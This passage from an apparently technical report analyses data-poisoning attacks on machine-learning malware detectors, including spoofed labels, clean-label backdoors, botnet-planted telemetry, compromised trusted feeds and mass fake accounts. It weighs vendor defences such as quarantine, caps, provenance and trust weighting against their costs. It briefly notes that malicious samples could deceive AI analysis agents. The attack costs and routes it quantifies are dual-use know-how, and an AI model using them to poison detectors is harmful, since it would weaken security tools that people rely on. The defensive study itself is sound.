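Lan and colleagues tried one defence, which removes a training file if its nearest neighbours mostly have the other label. It failed because the copies of TikTok are close to one another and all carry the malicious label, so each copy makes the others' labels look correct. With 100 copies and the looser threshold, the trees flagged TikTok as often as before. The strict threshold made the attack less successful, but the trees also missed more malware, and the random forests lost too much accuracy to be usable.

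### The Windows study and spoofing in both directions

Yang, Wang and colleagues collected 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malware, and labelled them with 13 antivirus engines they ran themselves in place of VirusTotal. They chose 60 targets, half malicious and half harmless. They trained eight detectors, which used six ways of turning a file into numbers, then added planted files to the training set and trained them again. With 100 planted files per target, the poisoned detectors got 92.08% of the targets wrong. The planted files for each target made up 0.06% of the training set, and those for all 60 made up 3.7%. The detectors' average F1 on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points in any setting.

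Six existing defences left between 82% and 87% of the attacks working. Five of them remove the 5% of files in each class that look most suspicious. The sixth, which left 86% working, splits the training set into five parts, trains a detector on each and has the detectors vote. If the split ignores who sent a file, each part gets about 20 of the 100 files planted for a target, and far fewer were often enough for an attack to work. A vendor with provenance records could put everything from one submitter into the same part, so that the submitter could influence only one of the five votes. This is only a suggestion, and it depends on recognising accounts that belong together.

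The 92% figure depends on the vendor collecting the planted files and training on them, and on the attacker being able to deal with all the engines that supply the labels. Both assumptions favour the attacker. In the experiment, a file counted as benign only if all 13 engines passed it, and the researchers could query each engine as often as they liked.

On the real VirusTotal, altering 30 harmless programs raised their average detections from 0 to 25.9, enough to count as malware under most rules. Altering 30 malicious programs lowered their average from 52.4 to 29.4, but a file with 29 detections still enters a training set as malware. So making harmless programs look malicious (defamation) worked on the real service, while passing malware off as benign has worked only in a laboratory, with 13 engines.

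The 90-day wait also works better against attacks that pass malware off as benign than against attacks that get a benign program flagged, because antivirus engines correct missed malware more readily than false alarms. A malicious file falsely labeled benign has to go undetected through 90 days of rescans, while an attacker who wants a rival's program flagged loses little by uploading early.

The sandbox rule partly closes this gap. Under the invented vendor's procedure, a flagged upload enters the malicious class only if it also behaves harmfully in a sandbox. Lan and colleagues report that their altered apps do nothing harmful when they run, so these would stay in quarantine and end up in the archive. So would real malware that does nothing harmful in the sandbox.

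For defamation, the vendor can also look at who made the genuine program. Altering an app breaks its developer's digital signature, and Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep lists of original signatures for some legitimate apps. A vendor that has the genuine program from its maker's release feed can also look for near-duplicates with conflicting labels, such as a signed original labeled benign and 100 unsigned, publicly uploaded copies labeled malicious. Sending the whole group to an analyst or leaving the copies out of training is safer than automatically relabeling the copies as benign, because criminals do hide malware in copies of popular programs. None of this helps small developers who don't sign their programs and don't supply them to antivirus companies.

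Besides a cap on similar files, Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend recording provenance, separating public submissions from trusted collections, and running extra checks on files that engines disagree about. They left testing these measures to future work, but their results for smaller numbers of planted files give some idea of what a cap on near-duplicates might achieve. The last column shows the detector that uses EMBER's features, the closest of the eight to the boosted trees discussed so far.

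| Planted files per target | Targets misclassified, average of eight detectors | Targets misclassified, EMBER-style detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 93% |
| 50 | 83% | 90% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% |
| 10 | 70% | 82% |
| 5 | 56% | 77% |

If a cap cut every group of 100 variants to five, more than half of these attacks would still work, and about three-quarters would against the EMBER-style detector. When Microsoft's engine alone supplied the labels, five files per target misled that detector every time. The cap would have to count each group as a single file, but the study did not test fewer than five files per target. A test with one file per target would be well worth running, because a near-duplicate cap is one of the few controls that false identities don't defeat.

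### Malware that enters a continuous feed with the wrong label

Vendors retrain on the samples they receive, and *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulates one round of this. Of its 12,500 Windows programs, 40% formed the vendor's existing training set, 20% formed the incoming feed, 20% were used to train a filter, and the rest were kept for testing. The simulated attacker altered working malware to get it past a detector built from public data, then sent it into the feed.

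When the vendor labelled this planted malware as benign and it made up 2.85% of the data, the detector's recall, the share of malware it catches, fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. More heavily altered files did less damage, even though they made up between 5% and 7% of the data, and recall stayed around 93%. When the vendor labelled the planted malware correctly, performance stayed about the same.

Most of the lost recall would probably come back if the vendor reset the detector's threshold to allow the original number of false alarms. The attack had moved the threshold from 0.60 to 0.79, which also cut the share of benign files flagged from 3.2% to 0.9%. The detector's ability to rank malicious files above benign ones, which doesn't depend on the threshold, barely changed, going from 0.9922 to 0.9918. A vendor that sets its threshold automatically and looks only at the false alarm rate might not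 notice the attack.

Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter in front of the training set, made of three small classifiers that each look at a different kind of feature. A file goes into training without further checks only if all three agree. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of clean files. The classifier that looks at file structure caught 94.2% by itself. The heavily altered version of the attack had lowered the detector's recall only a little. They describe the lighter version, which did more damage, as highly detectable too.

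This content check still depends on where files come from, because the vendor trains the three classifiers on a separate collection that the attacker hasn't reached. If the vendor built that collection from last year's uploads, a patient attacker could already have poisoned the filter. The vendor's reference set is the natural source for the collection, although a few thousand verified files may be too few to train a good filter.

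Quarantine is probably the most important control, because the attack depends on planted malware getting the wrong label. To get through, that malware has to go undetected by every engine for 90 days, show nothing malicious in a sandbox and turn up on two customers' machines. The attacker also needs 627,000 public uploads to reach 2.85% of the invented vendor's total weight, which takes more than 31,000 accounts at 20 files per account. The paper calls its evaluation preliminary, and its 12,500-file training set is tiny by a vendor's standards, so the real requirement could be higher or lower.

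### Files that spread on real machines

The attackers in these studies work through uploads or an open feed. Criminals who run a botnet, a network of infected computers, can also place files on infected computers that belong to the vendor's customers, and those files reach the vendor as telemetry. The provenance record is then accurate, because the devices exist, their owners bought licences years ago, and the files did appear on them on the recorded dates. *Jigsaw Puzzle* lists antivirus clients and honeypots among the channels through which vendors collect samples, but its experiments do not spread files this way, so this account of the botnet route is based on reasoning alone.

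Suppose criminals control 2,000 computers with the vendor's product installed and want to plant the one-family backdoor at a rate of 0.1%. Files from telemetry have a weight of 1, so the criminals need only 5,500 files, a quarter of what they would need with public uploads. If they place each file on two machines, every infected machine reports five or six unfamiliar programs over several months. That is below the cap of 20 and would not look odd, since most harmless files in telemetry appear on a single device. Using two machines per file also satisfies the requirement for independent sightings, the only quarantine rule that hindered the backdoor attacks.

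The best clue to planted files, if there is one, is which devices they appear on. A rare program that a firm wrote for itself appears on that firm's computers, whereas the planted files appear together on the same otherwise unrelated machines, in different countries and companies. A vendor could search its records for groups of devices that share several rare files but not an employer or a software supplier. When it finds the botnet's malware on a device, it could also stop counting every sighting from that device since the infection began. Both methods need device histories that go back months, and the second works only once the vendor has detected the botnet.

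A single program with real users adds little to a poisoning attack. A free utility with 40,000 honest users would pass every check on its history, but it is only one file in the training set, and the cap counts its later versions together because they are near-duplicates. To reach 5,500 files this way, an attacker would have to publish thousands of different programs and find users for all of them.

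Real malware with correct labels mostly does little harm as poison, which fits what Dolejš and colleagues found when they labelled the planted files correctly. An attacker might still defame a rival's product by spreading malware that resembles it and letting honeypots collect the samples. The labels would be correct, the sandbox would confirm them and the source would be genuine, so these checks would not stop the attack. The best protection is to include the rival's own program in the training set as trusted goodware with full weight.

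### Intruders in a trusted source

Suppose intruders break into the build system of a company that makes accounting software and hide a password stealer in the next update. The company signs the update with its real key, and 40,000 customers install it. The security vendor receives the update through the company's own release feed, so the recorded origin is correct, and the signature is valid.

The controls make a malicious update from a trusted company more dangerous in some respects. A high-trust file stays in quarantine for 30 days instead of 90. If no engine flags it and the sandbox detects nothing malicious, the vendor releases it as goodware without requiring any sightings, though this update would have 40,000 anyway. It then enters training with a weight of 1. The update would also pass a check against the list of original signatures that Lan and colleagues suggest as a defense against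 label spoofing, because the legitimate company did release it.

One bad update probably harms the customers who install it more than the detector, because it is one file among ten million and the cap groups it with the legitimate versions that came before. The risk to the detector grows when intruders use the feed to deliver many files. They need 5,500 files through a trusted feed to plant 0.1% of the total weight, compared with 22,000 through public uploads. Trust weights limit the influence of weak sources but give more influence to anyone who breaks into a trusted one.

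Several controls still help. A software maker that usually sends 300 new files a month and suddenly sends 5,000 should trigger the burst check, unless it happens to be releasing a new product. A cap on each partner's total weight limits the damage from any one break-in. If the software maker discovers the intruders within 30 days, the files never leave quarantine. The vendor should also run files from trusted sources through the same scans and sandbox as other files, and send conflicting results to an analyst, so that it doesn't rely on the source's reputation alone.

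If the company discovers the break-in later, the vendor can use the provenance records to withdraw the affected files and retrain, as in the Partner 7 example. The vendor can keep any file that a time-stamping service countersigned before the intruders arrived, even if the file reached the training set much later. Testing the detector without one partner's files for one week might also expose a large batch of wrongly labelled files before anyone at the partner notices, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

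Intruders who get into a company that supplies labels don't need to submit files of their own, because they can change its verdicts on files that honest people sent. Each file takes the lower of its source's weight and its labeller's, so a trusted source can't give a mislabelled file more weight than the labeller has.

### Many accounts and early uploads

An attacker can help any attack on public uploads get past the controls by using false identities and uploading files slowly and well in advance. Date checks then become much less useful, because the files don't arrive in a burst and their first-seen dates really are old. Quarantine remains useful only if releasing a file requires evidence beyond the passage of time, such as sightings on customers' machines or harmful behavior in a sandbox.

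Because of the cap per submitter, an attacker needs more accounts to send more files. The number of accounts needed depends heavily on whether poisoning takes a fixed share of the training set or a fixed number of files, which the published experiments leave open. A bigger collection makes the attack harder only if poisoning takes a fixed share. The table works out both cases for the invented vendor, assuming that each account sends 20 files and that the attacker sends extra files to make up for the trust weight of 0.25.

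| Attack | Planted files in the study | Accounts needed if the share must stay the same | Accounts needed if the number of files is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor for any malware, Severi and colleagues | 6,000 (1%) | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| Backdoor for one family, Yang, Chen and colleagues | about 100 (0.1%) | 1,100 | 20 |
| One target, Windows, Yang, Wang and colleagues | 100 (0.06%) | 660 | 20 |
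| One target, Android, Lan and colleagues | 5 (0.015%) | 165 | 1 |

For targeted attacks, the last column is probably closer to the truth. The planted files only have to outweigh the honest files that resemble the target, and a training set of ten million files may contain few more of those than a set of 30,000. If so, one person with one account could attack a single program, and no cap per submitter would stop them. The vendor would have to rely on the near-duplicate search, the sandbox and the genuine program's own record. A general backdoor has to outweigh a wider range of honest goodware, so the share of planted files is likely to matter more for that kind of attack.

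An attacker with many accounts also leaves more traces, such as accounts whose files no one else has submitted. A vendor may not notice these accounts among thousands of honest newcomers until it finds one planted file to start from.

### Attacks against controls

The table shows how each attack should fare against the controls. Its entries are inferred from what each attack requires, because the experiments described here measured the attacks without these controls in place.

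| Attack | Provenance record | Date checks | Quarantine | Trust weight | Caps | Training without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor in uploads | Clean-up after discovery | Catch careless bursts | Strong if it requires independent sightings, otherwise useless | Slight | Submitter cap raises the cost; near-duplicate cap does little | Blind until marked malware appears |
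| Harmless program spoofed as malware | Shows the genuine publisher | Catch careless bursts | Strong if a sandbox must confirm harm; rescans do little | Helps if the genuine program is in the training set | Near-duplicate cap helps, but a handful of files may be enough | Works if the reference set includes the target |
| Malware spoofed as harmless | Clean-up after discovery | Catch careless bursts | Strong, since engines usually catch up | Slight | Near-duplicate cap helps, with the same limit | Works if the reference set includes the family |
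| Mass mislabelling to ruin the detector | Identifies the source | Catch bursts | Strong for missed malware, weaker for false alarms | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Files spread through infected customers | Links the devices afterwards | None | Weak, because the sightings are real | None, since telemetry has a high weight | Limit each device and each group of similar files | Blind to a backdoor |
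| Intruders in a trusted source | Strong once the vendor knows the dates | Catch unusual volume | Helps if the source discovers the break-in in time | Works in the intruders' favour | A cap per partner limits the damage | Finds large batches of bad labels |
| Many accounts and early uploads | Links the accounts afterwards | None | Only the sightings and sandbox rules still help | Multiplies the files needed by a constant | Submitter cap raises the cost; near-duplicate cap unaffected | Weak, because the files are scattered |

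## What the controls cost in labels, data and coverage

Quarantine, caps and requirements for independent sightings keep files out of training or reduce their influence, and nearly all the files they affect were submitted honestly. These controls take up scanning and analysts' time, make the vendor's training set older, and cause false alarms on software it no longer trains on. Some of these effects hurt small companies more than large ones.

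### The backlog

Van Liebergen and colleagues collected 235 million samples in a year, or about 640,000 a day. A 30-day hold would keep about 19 million of them waiting at any time, and a 90-day hold about 58 million. A vendor that takes the whole VirusTotal feed would have a larger backlog, because for the first 11 months the researchers kept only reports with at least one detection. In the last month they kept every report, and an average of 1.03 million new files arrived each day. At that rate, a 30-day hold would keep 31 million files waiting, and a 90-day hold 93 million.

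At an assumed average of 2 megabytes each, 93 million files take up about 190 terabytes, which is affordable to store. Rescanning them is harder. If the vendor scans each file on three consecutive days at the end of its hold, it needs about 3.1 million scans a day, while VirusTotal's feed carried about 1.7 million reports a day for all its users. The vendor would have to run the engines itself or rescan only the files whose verdicts seem likely to change.

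Files also arrive unevenly. Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018), in *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, counted the files one large security company received from its feeds in the last quarter of a year. Excluding the short final week, weekly totals ranged from 4.5 million to 8.7 million. A 90-day queue smooths out such swings, but analysts with fixed hours cannot.

In return, the vendor corrects some labels. Van Liebergen's team found 600,000 files in the year that no engine flagged at first and at least four flagged later, or about 1,600 a day. With a million arrivals a day, the hold delays more than 600 files for each label that changes this way. Half of the changes came within seven days, but the average was 23.8 days because some took far longer. A 30-day hold should therefore catch most ordinary labelling errors. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of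 how criminals deliver malware, notes that VirusTotal sometimes needs months or years to flag a malicious file. The extra 60 days mainly help against files that are flagged late and planted files.

### Analysts' time

If a vendor sends 0.1% of 640,000 daily files to analysts, the analysts have 640 files to examine a day. *Unveiling Zeus* (2013), a paper on classifying one family of banking malware, reports that experts can need more than ten hours on average to characterise a sample they have not seen before. At ten hours each, 640 files a day would occupy 800 analysts working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

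More recent estimates are no lower. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues say in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) that an experienced analyst takes hours to weeks to examine one program in detail, and that a junior analyst may take three times as long. These estimates are rough. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) says that precise measurement is impossible and that its own timings could be off by a day.

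A training label doesn't require detailed analysis, though, because the vendor only needs to know whether the file is malicious. If an analyst could determine that in 15 minutes, 640 files would take 20 analysts an eight-hour day. Fifteen minutes is optimistic for a file designed to look harmless.

AI agents may reduce the work of analysing samples. Raff's paper describes a 2025 Cisco study in which several agents analysed one fairly simple piece of malware in 46 minutes. At that rate, 21 such systems could process 640 files a day, and newer models may be faster. But the Cisco sample had few defences against analysis, and the paper warns that malicious content could deceive a security agent. A vendor that uses agents should record which verdicts came from them, so that it can withdraw those verdicts if somebody finds a way to fool the agents.

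The published experiments on review budgets used much smaller streams of files. In the simulation by Miller and colleagues, 80 reviews a day raised detection from 72% to 89%, ten a day raised it to 77%, and more than 80 added little. But their collection grew by only about 1,200 programs a day, so 80 reviews covered nearly 7% of new programs. Reviewing the same share of 640,000 files a day would take about 42,000 reviews.

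A vendor probably doesn't need that many reviews, because much of its stream consists of slight variations on old malware. Miller's team expected larger training sets to need more reviews, but pointed out that a vendor can train on a subset of its files. A random sample of 1.1 million files was enough for their detector to outperform the engines on VirusTotal.

The detector also tolerated some reviewer mistakes. It still caught 82% of malware when the simulated reviewers recognised only 90% of malware and wrongly labelled 5% of harmless files as malicious. This favours many quick reviews over a few thorough ones, at least when mistakes are random, as they were in the simulation. An attacker would instead choose files that reviewers tend to misjudge.

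### Choosing which files to label

In active learning, the vendor asks analysts to label only the new files whose labels seem likely to improve the detector most. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware with language models, describes this as the main way to keep detectors up to date, but a costly and slow one. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) measured how well a detector can be kept up to date with a limited number of labels in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*.

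They used 1.5 million Windows files from the two older EMBER datasets, covering 2017 and 2018. They trained a classifier on the first month and tested it on each later month. After each test, they added labels for some of that month's files and retrained. The table shows the average share of malware that the classifier caught at a false alarm rate of 1%. The last column gives the best result among the seven selection methods they tried on this dataset, including random choice, though a vendor could not know in advance which method would do best.

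| Share of each month's files labelled | Files chosen at random | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| 1% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| 2% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| 5% | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| All | 86.7% | 86.7% |

Ten per cent of an average month is about 6,250 files, or 200 a day, and 1% is about 20 a day. A vendor that sends 0.1% of its files to analysts labels a tenth of the smallest share in the table, but that is 640 files a day, more than Minnei's team labelled at any setting except labelling every file. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of labelled files matters.

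With a small labeling budget, choosing files at random did almost as well as the best method, and one method did worse than never retraining. The more complex methods become worthwhile at budgets of 5% or 10%. Random choice also suits a vendor worried about poisoning, because an attacker can't design files to avoid being chosen.

Letting the detector label new files itself takes almost no labelling effort, but it didn't work when Minnei's team tried it. Their classifier added the files it was most confident about to its training data, with its own verdicts as labels. Its detection rate fell to between 47% and 52%, below the 56.6% of the classifier they never retrained. *ADAPT* (2025) proposes a more careful form of self-labelling and reports that it can delay the decline, but says that labelled data may eventually become necessary. Neither result involved an attacker. If an attacker had caused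 a detector to pass a family of malware, the detector would label new members of that family benign and train on them.

Grouping similar files also saves effort, because an analyst can examine a few files and apply the verdict to the rest. Van Liebergen's team took 15 hours to group all 235 million samples by a shared structural feature. They found 190,000 files with no detections in 29,000 groups where most files had several detections. An analyst could check those groups instead of each file. The saving depends on the groups being pure, so a vendor should still check a sample of the low-trust files in each group.

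### Malware missed because of the delay

A hold makes the newest training data older. None of the experiments described here directly measures how much that reduces detection, but Minnei's results allow a rough estimate. The Windows classifier that was never retrained caught 30 percentage points less malware than the one updated monthly with every label, and its newest training data was on average 11 months older. If the loss built up evenly, detection fell by about 2.7 points for each month of delay. A 30-day hold would then lower detection by about 3 points and a 90-day hold by about 8.

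The estimate is probably too high for Windows. The classifier that wasn't updated also trained on much less data, and the two EMBER releases used different sampling methods, which created a jump between 2017 and 2018. Minnei's team also tested Android classifiers, which lost only 7 to 11 points over ten quarters, or less than one point a month. The EMBER2024 classifier still did well on most malware from the 12 weeks after its training data ended.

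Very short delays seem to do little harm. Miller's team varied how often they retrained, and the benefit of retraining more often began to shrink at about two weeks. The experiment did not test a hold, but a hold also leaves the detector without the latest files.

The loss is also greatest when a malware family is new. Holding back another variant of a well-known worm hardly matters. In van Liebergen's collection, a labelling tool could assign 62% of new samples to a family on the day they first appeared, which means that engines already recognised them. To reduce the loss, a vendor can let analysts release a few confirmed samples of each new family immediately.

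A vendor can also run a fast detector beside a slow one. The slow detector trains only on files that have finished quarantine, while the fast one also trains on recent arrivals, using provisional labels. The vendor treats a file as malicious if either detector flags it, so the fast detector can add detections but can't clear a file that the slow one flags. An attacker who plants a backdoor in this week's uploads therefore can't use it to get malware past the slow detector until those uploads leave quarantine.

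But the fast detector adds false alarms. If the vendor can tolerate 0.1% of harmless files flagged and the two detectors make different mistakes, each can use only about half of that allowance, which lowers the detection rate of both. The fast detector also gives an attacker a quicker way to get a rival's program flagged. The vendor could therefore have the fast detector send the files it flags for a closer scan and leave automatic blocking to the slow one. These effects follow from the design, and a vendor would have to measure their size on its own data.

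### Harmless files found on one machine

Requiring independent sightings gives the strongest protection against clean-label backdoors, but it also discards the most goodware. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) studied program files reported by Norton antivirus customers and found that 94% appear on a single machine. A rule that requires each hash to appear on two machines would send almost all such files to the archive.

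Most of these files are ordinary. Li's team found that the largest cause is Microsoft's .NET software, which often compiles itself on the customer's computer and produces a different file on each machine. Other programs contain the customer's licence key or serial number. Some tools modify a program to protect it against copying, and interrupted downloads leave fragments with their own hashes.

Many copies are therefore versions of software that the vendor already knows. If the vendor counts sightings per group of near-duplicates instead of per hash, locally compiled copies of one program on two machines can count as sightings of the same software. As with the cap on near-duplicates, the vendor should then give the group's weight to its most trusted members. Counting by group helps with common software but not with a payroll tool that one company wrote for itself.

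Excluding rare files would also remove malware. Among the known malicious files in the Norton data, the share found on only one machine rose from 75% in 2012 to 86% in 2015. The vendor could exempt files when it has good evidence that they are malicious, but its training data would then include rare malware and almost no rare goodware. A classifier trained on that data could learn to treat rare software as malicious.

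Even a detector trained for this purpose raises many false alarms on such files. Li's team had 16 million harmless files and 200,000 malicious ones, and their classifier caught 92% of the malicious files while flagging 1.4% of the harmless ones. If those rates held for all files found on only one machine, with 80 harmless files for each malicious one, the classifier would raise about 1.2 false alarms for every correct one. The team reduced false alarms by first removing groups of obviously harmless files, such as those that certain developer tools generate. A vendor without rare goodware to study could not easily identify those groups.

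Waiting doesn't produce reliable labels for most rare files. Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci (2017), in *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, analysed seven months of downloads and found that over 83% of the files still had no reliable verdict two years later. More than 69% of the machines had downloaded at least one of these unlabelled files. So quarantine archives the kind of files that most customers download.

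Miller's results suggest how many more false alarms a detector raises on programs it hasn't trained on. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files overall, the detector flagged 0.2% of harmless programs on their first appearance, before it could have trained on them. Customers of the large vendor in van Liebergen's comparison reported 686.5 million different files in a month, so the additional 0.1 percentage points would mean nearly 700,000 more false alarms a month. A real vendor would suppress many of these with lists of known good files, but such lists are least complete for rare software.

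Raff's team warn that a classifier whose benign training samples come only from openly licensed projects is trained on little proprietary software and may make errors on some of the world's most widely used programs. A vendor that cuts public uploads and relies on a package repository can therefore lose coverage of popular software as well as rare software.

### When the detector learns the source

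If malware comes mostly from one source and goodware from another, a classifier can separate the classes by features that reveal the source. For example, a training set might take harmless Android apps from Google Play and malware from other app shops. Many Play apps contain Google's payment code, while apps from shops that don't support it seldom do, so the classifier may learn to treat that code as a sign of safety. It would then score well on a test set built the same way and badly on harmless apps from other shops.

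In the invented vendor's set of ten million files, uploads supply 4.5 million of the five million malicious files but only 1.5 million of the five million benign ones. Someone who knew only whether a file was an upload could guess its label correctly 80% of the time. Reducing the weight of uploads to 0.25 doesn't help, because it reduces the weight of malicious and benign uploads by the same factor. Once the vendor rescales the two classes to equal total weight, the guess is still right about 80% of the time.

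To remove the clue, the vendor would have to give malware and goodware equal total weight within each source. For uploads, it could weight each malicious file at one third and each benign file at 1. For the other sources, it could weight each malicious file at 1 and each benign file at one seventh. This reduces the effective amount of data about as much as trust weighting did, to the equivalent of 6.2 million equally weighted files.

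Giving benign uploads more weight also helps an attacker. The 6,000 planted benign uploads from the earlier example would make up 0.15% of the total weight, up from 0.06% without weights. Multiplying the weights of all uploads by 0.25 would only reduce this to 0.09% and would leave the equivalent of 4.4 million files. So the vendor has to choose between a detector that relies on signs of the source and one that gives benign uploads more influence. More verified goodware of the kinds people upload would make this choice easier, because trusted files could then supply the same variety.

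Before paying for a fix, the vendor can check whether the detector relies on a file's source. One test is to score the detector on malware from telemetry and goodware from uploads, the reverse of the usual pairing. Another is to train a small classifier to guess the source of benign files from the features the detector uses. If the classifier guesses well, the detector could also be using those features to tell sources apart, though it may not be.

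Trusting one kind of goodware too much creates a similar weakness. Software makers usually sign the programs in their release feeds, but van Liebergen's team found signatures on only 3.7% of the Windows programs on VirusTotal. A classifier trained on those two sources could easily learn that signed programs are safe. Criminals can steal signing certificates or obtain them under false names. Trend Micro's *Understanding Code Signing Abuse in Malware Campaigns* covers such abuse. The vendor should therefore include signed malware and unsigned goodware in its training set, and treat a signature as evidence of who released a file, not of its safety.

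### Keeping identifiers

Most of the controls require the vendor to know which files came from the same person or machine, so it has to keep personal data that it might otherwise delete. Security products can collect a lot of data. For example, *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) used about 3.65 million samples from sensors that captured every file staff at two companies downloaded, including email attachments.

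Customers can limit the telemetry a vendor collects. Ugarte-Pedrero's team left telemetry out of their study partly because some customers' settings allow a vendor to collect only hashes, and because the files can contain confidential information. A vendor can still use hashes alone for first-seen dates and sighting counts, but not for training.

Replacing names with codes only partly protects customers. A program that contains one customer's licence key has a hash unique to that customer, so the hash can identify a machine even after the vendor deletes the device code.

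Changing the codes every month protects people better but weakens the caps, because each account's limit resets each month. The attacker who needed 660 accounts in the earlier example would need only 110 if they spread the files over six months. A longer-lived code prevents this but gives anyone who steals the records a longer history of each customer.

A vendor could keep the key in a separate system that only answers questions such as how many files a submitter has sent since January, so the training system would never receive the codes. Deleting device records when a file leaves quarantine would also help, but the vendor could no longer discount sightings from machines later found to belong to a botnet.

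Some countries also require companies to keep data within their borders, which Raff's team say prevents anyone from building a central, globally representative dataset. A vendor could still count submissions separately in each region and combine only the totals, but an attacker with accounts in several regions would then get a separate allowance in each.

### Comparing policies

The table compares six policies for a vendor that receives 1.03 million files a day. The third row assumes that six in ten files come from low-trust sources. The estimates of lost detection are the rough ones from above.

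| Policy | Files waiting | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every file at once | None | About 1,600 malicious files a day enter as goodware, and planted files get in sooner | A vendor whose own analysts or software makers supply the labels |
| Hold every file for 30 days | 31 million | Up to 3 points of detection | A public dataset or a team that needs one simple rule |
| Hold for 30 or 90 days depending on source | 68 million | Up to 8 points on new malware that only low-trust sources supply | A large vendor with reliable provenance records and telemetry |
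| Release files with at least four detections at once, hold the rest for 90 days | 55 million | An easier route for attacks that get harmless programs flagged | A vendor that worries mainly about missed malware |
| Run a fast detector beside a slow one | As for the slow detector's hold | Two detectors to train and run, and more false alarms | A vendor that can scan doubtful files more closely |
| Drop public uploads | None from uploads | Early warnings, many kinds of malware, and some goodware | A vendor that can collect copies of files from its own customers |

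The fourth policy applies strict rules to goodware and looser ones to malware. Waiting mostly improves the benign labels, because the engines' early mistakes are mostly missed malware. Releasing the 41% of new files that have at least four detections on their first scan shortens the 90-day queue from 93 million files to 55 million. To limit false positives, the vendor can also hold flagged files that closely resemble trusted goodware.

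This policy also makes the malware in the training set up to 90 days newer than most of the goodware, which can teach a classifier to treat new files as suspicious. Feeds from software makers reduce this mismatch, because a vendor can add a trusted maker's new versions to the benign class after a short hold.

A large vendor with telemetry benefits most from holds that depend on the source. It can see whether customers use an uploaded program, its analysts can resolve the conflicts that matter, and its own detections partly make up for the delay. Its greatest risk is probably false alarms, because it has the most customers to disturb. A company that sells mainly to firms with their own in-house software should be especially reluctant to discard rare goodware. It could ask those firms to submit their programs directly, so that the origin of each program is known.

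The choice is harder for a small vendor with no telemetry. Ugarte-Pedrero's team mention companies that subscribe to malware feeds but have no product on customers' machines. These companies seldom learn how a file was collected, because people who submit files to VirusTotal don't say. A hold that depends on the source would therefore be long for almost every file. The rule requiring independent sightings would also block all their uploaded goodware, because they have no machines on which to see a file again.

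It can use uploads only for malware and take goodware from software makers, package repositories and programs it installs itself. It would then have to check whether the detector is learning to recognize a file's source instead of whether the file is malicious, and it would still know little about rare software. Paying a larger vendor for counts of how many machines have each file might help it more than another malware feed.

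It doesn't need the whole stream, either. If it chooses 1% of the feed at random, it receives about 10,300 files a day, and a 90-day hold keeps fewer than a million files waiting. One or two analysts could review ten files a day if each review took an hour, which would cover 0.1% of the sampled files. Sampling also forces an attacker who needs a fixed number of planted files to upload 100 times as many, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who needs only a fixed share.
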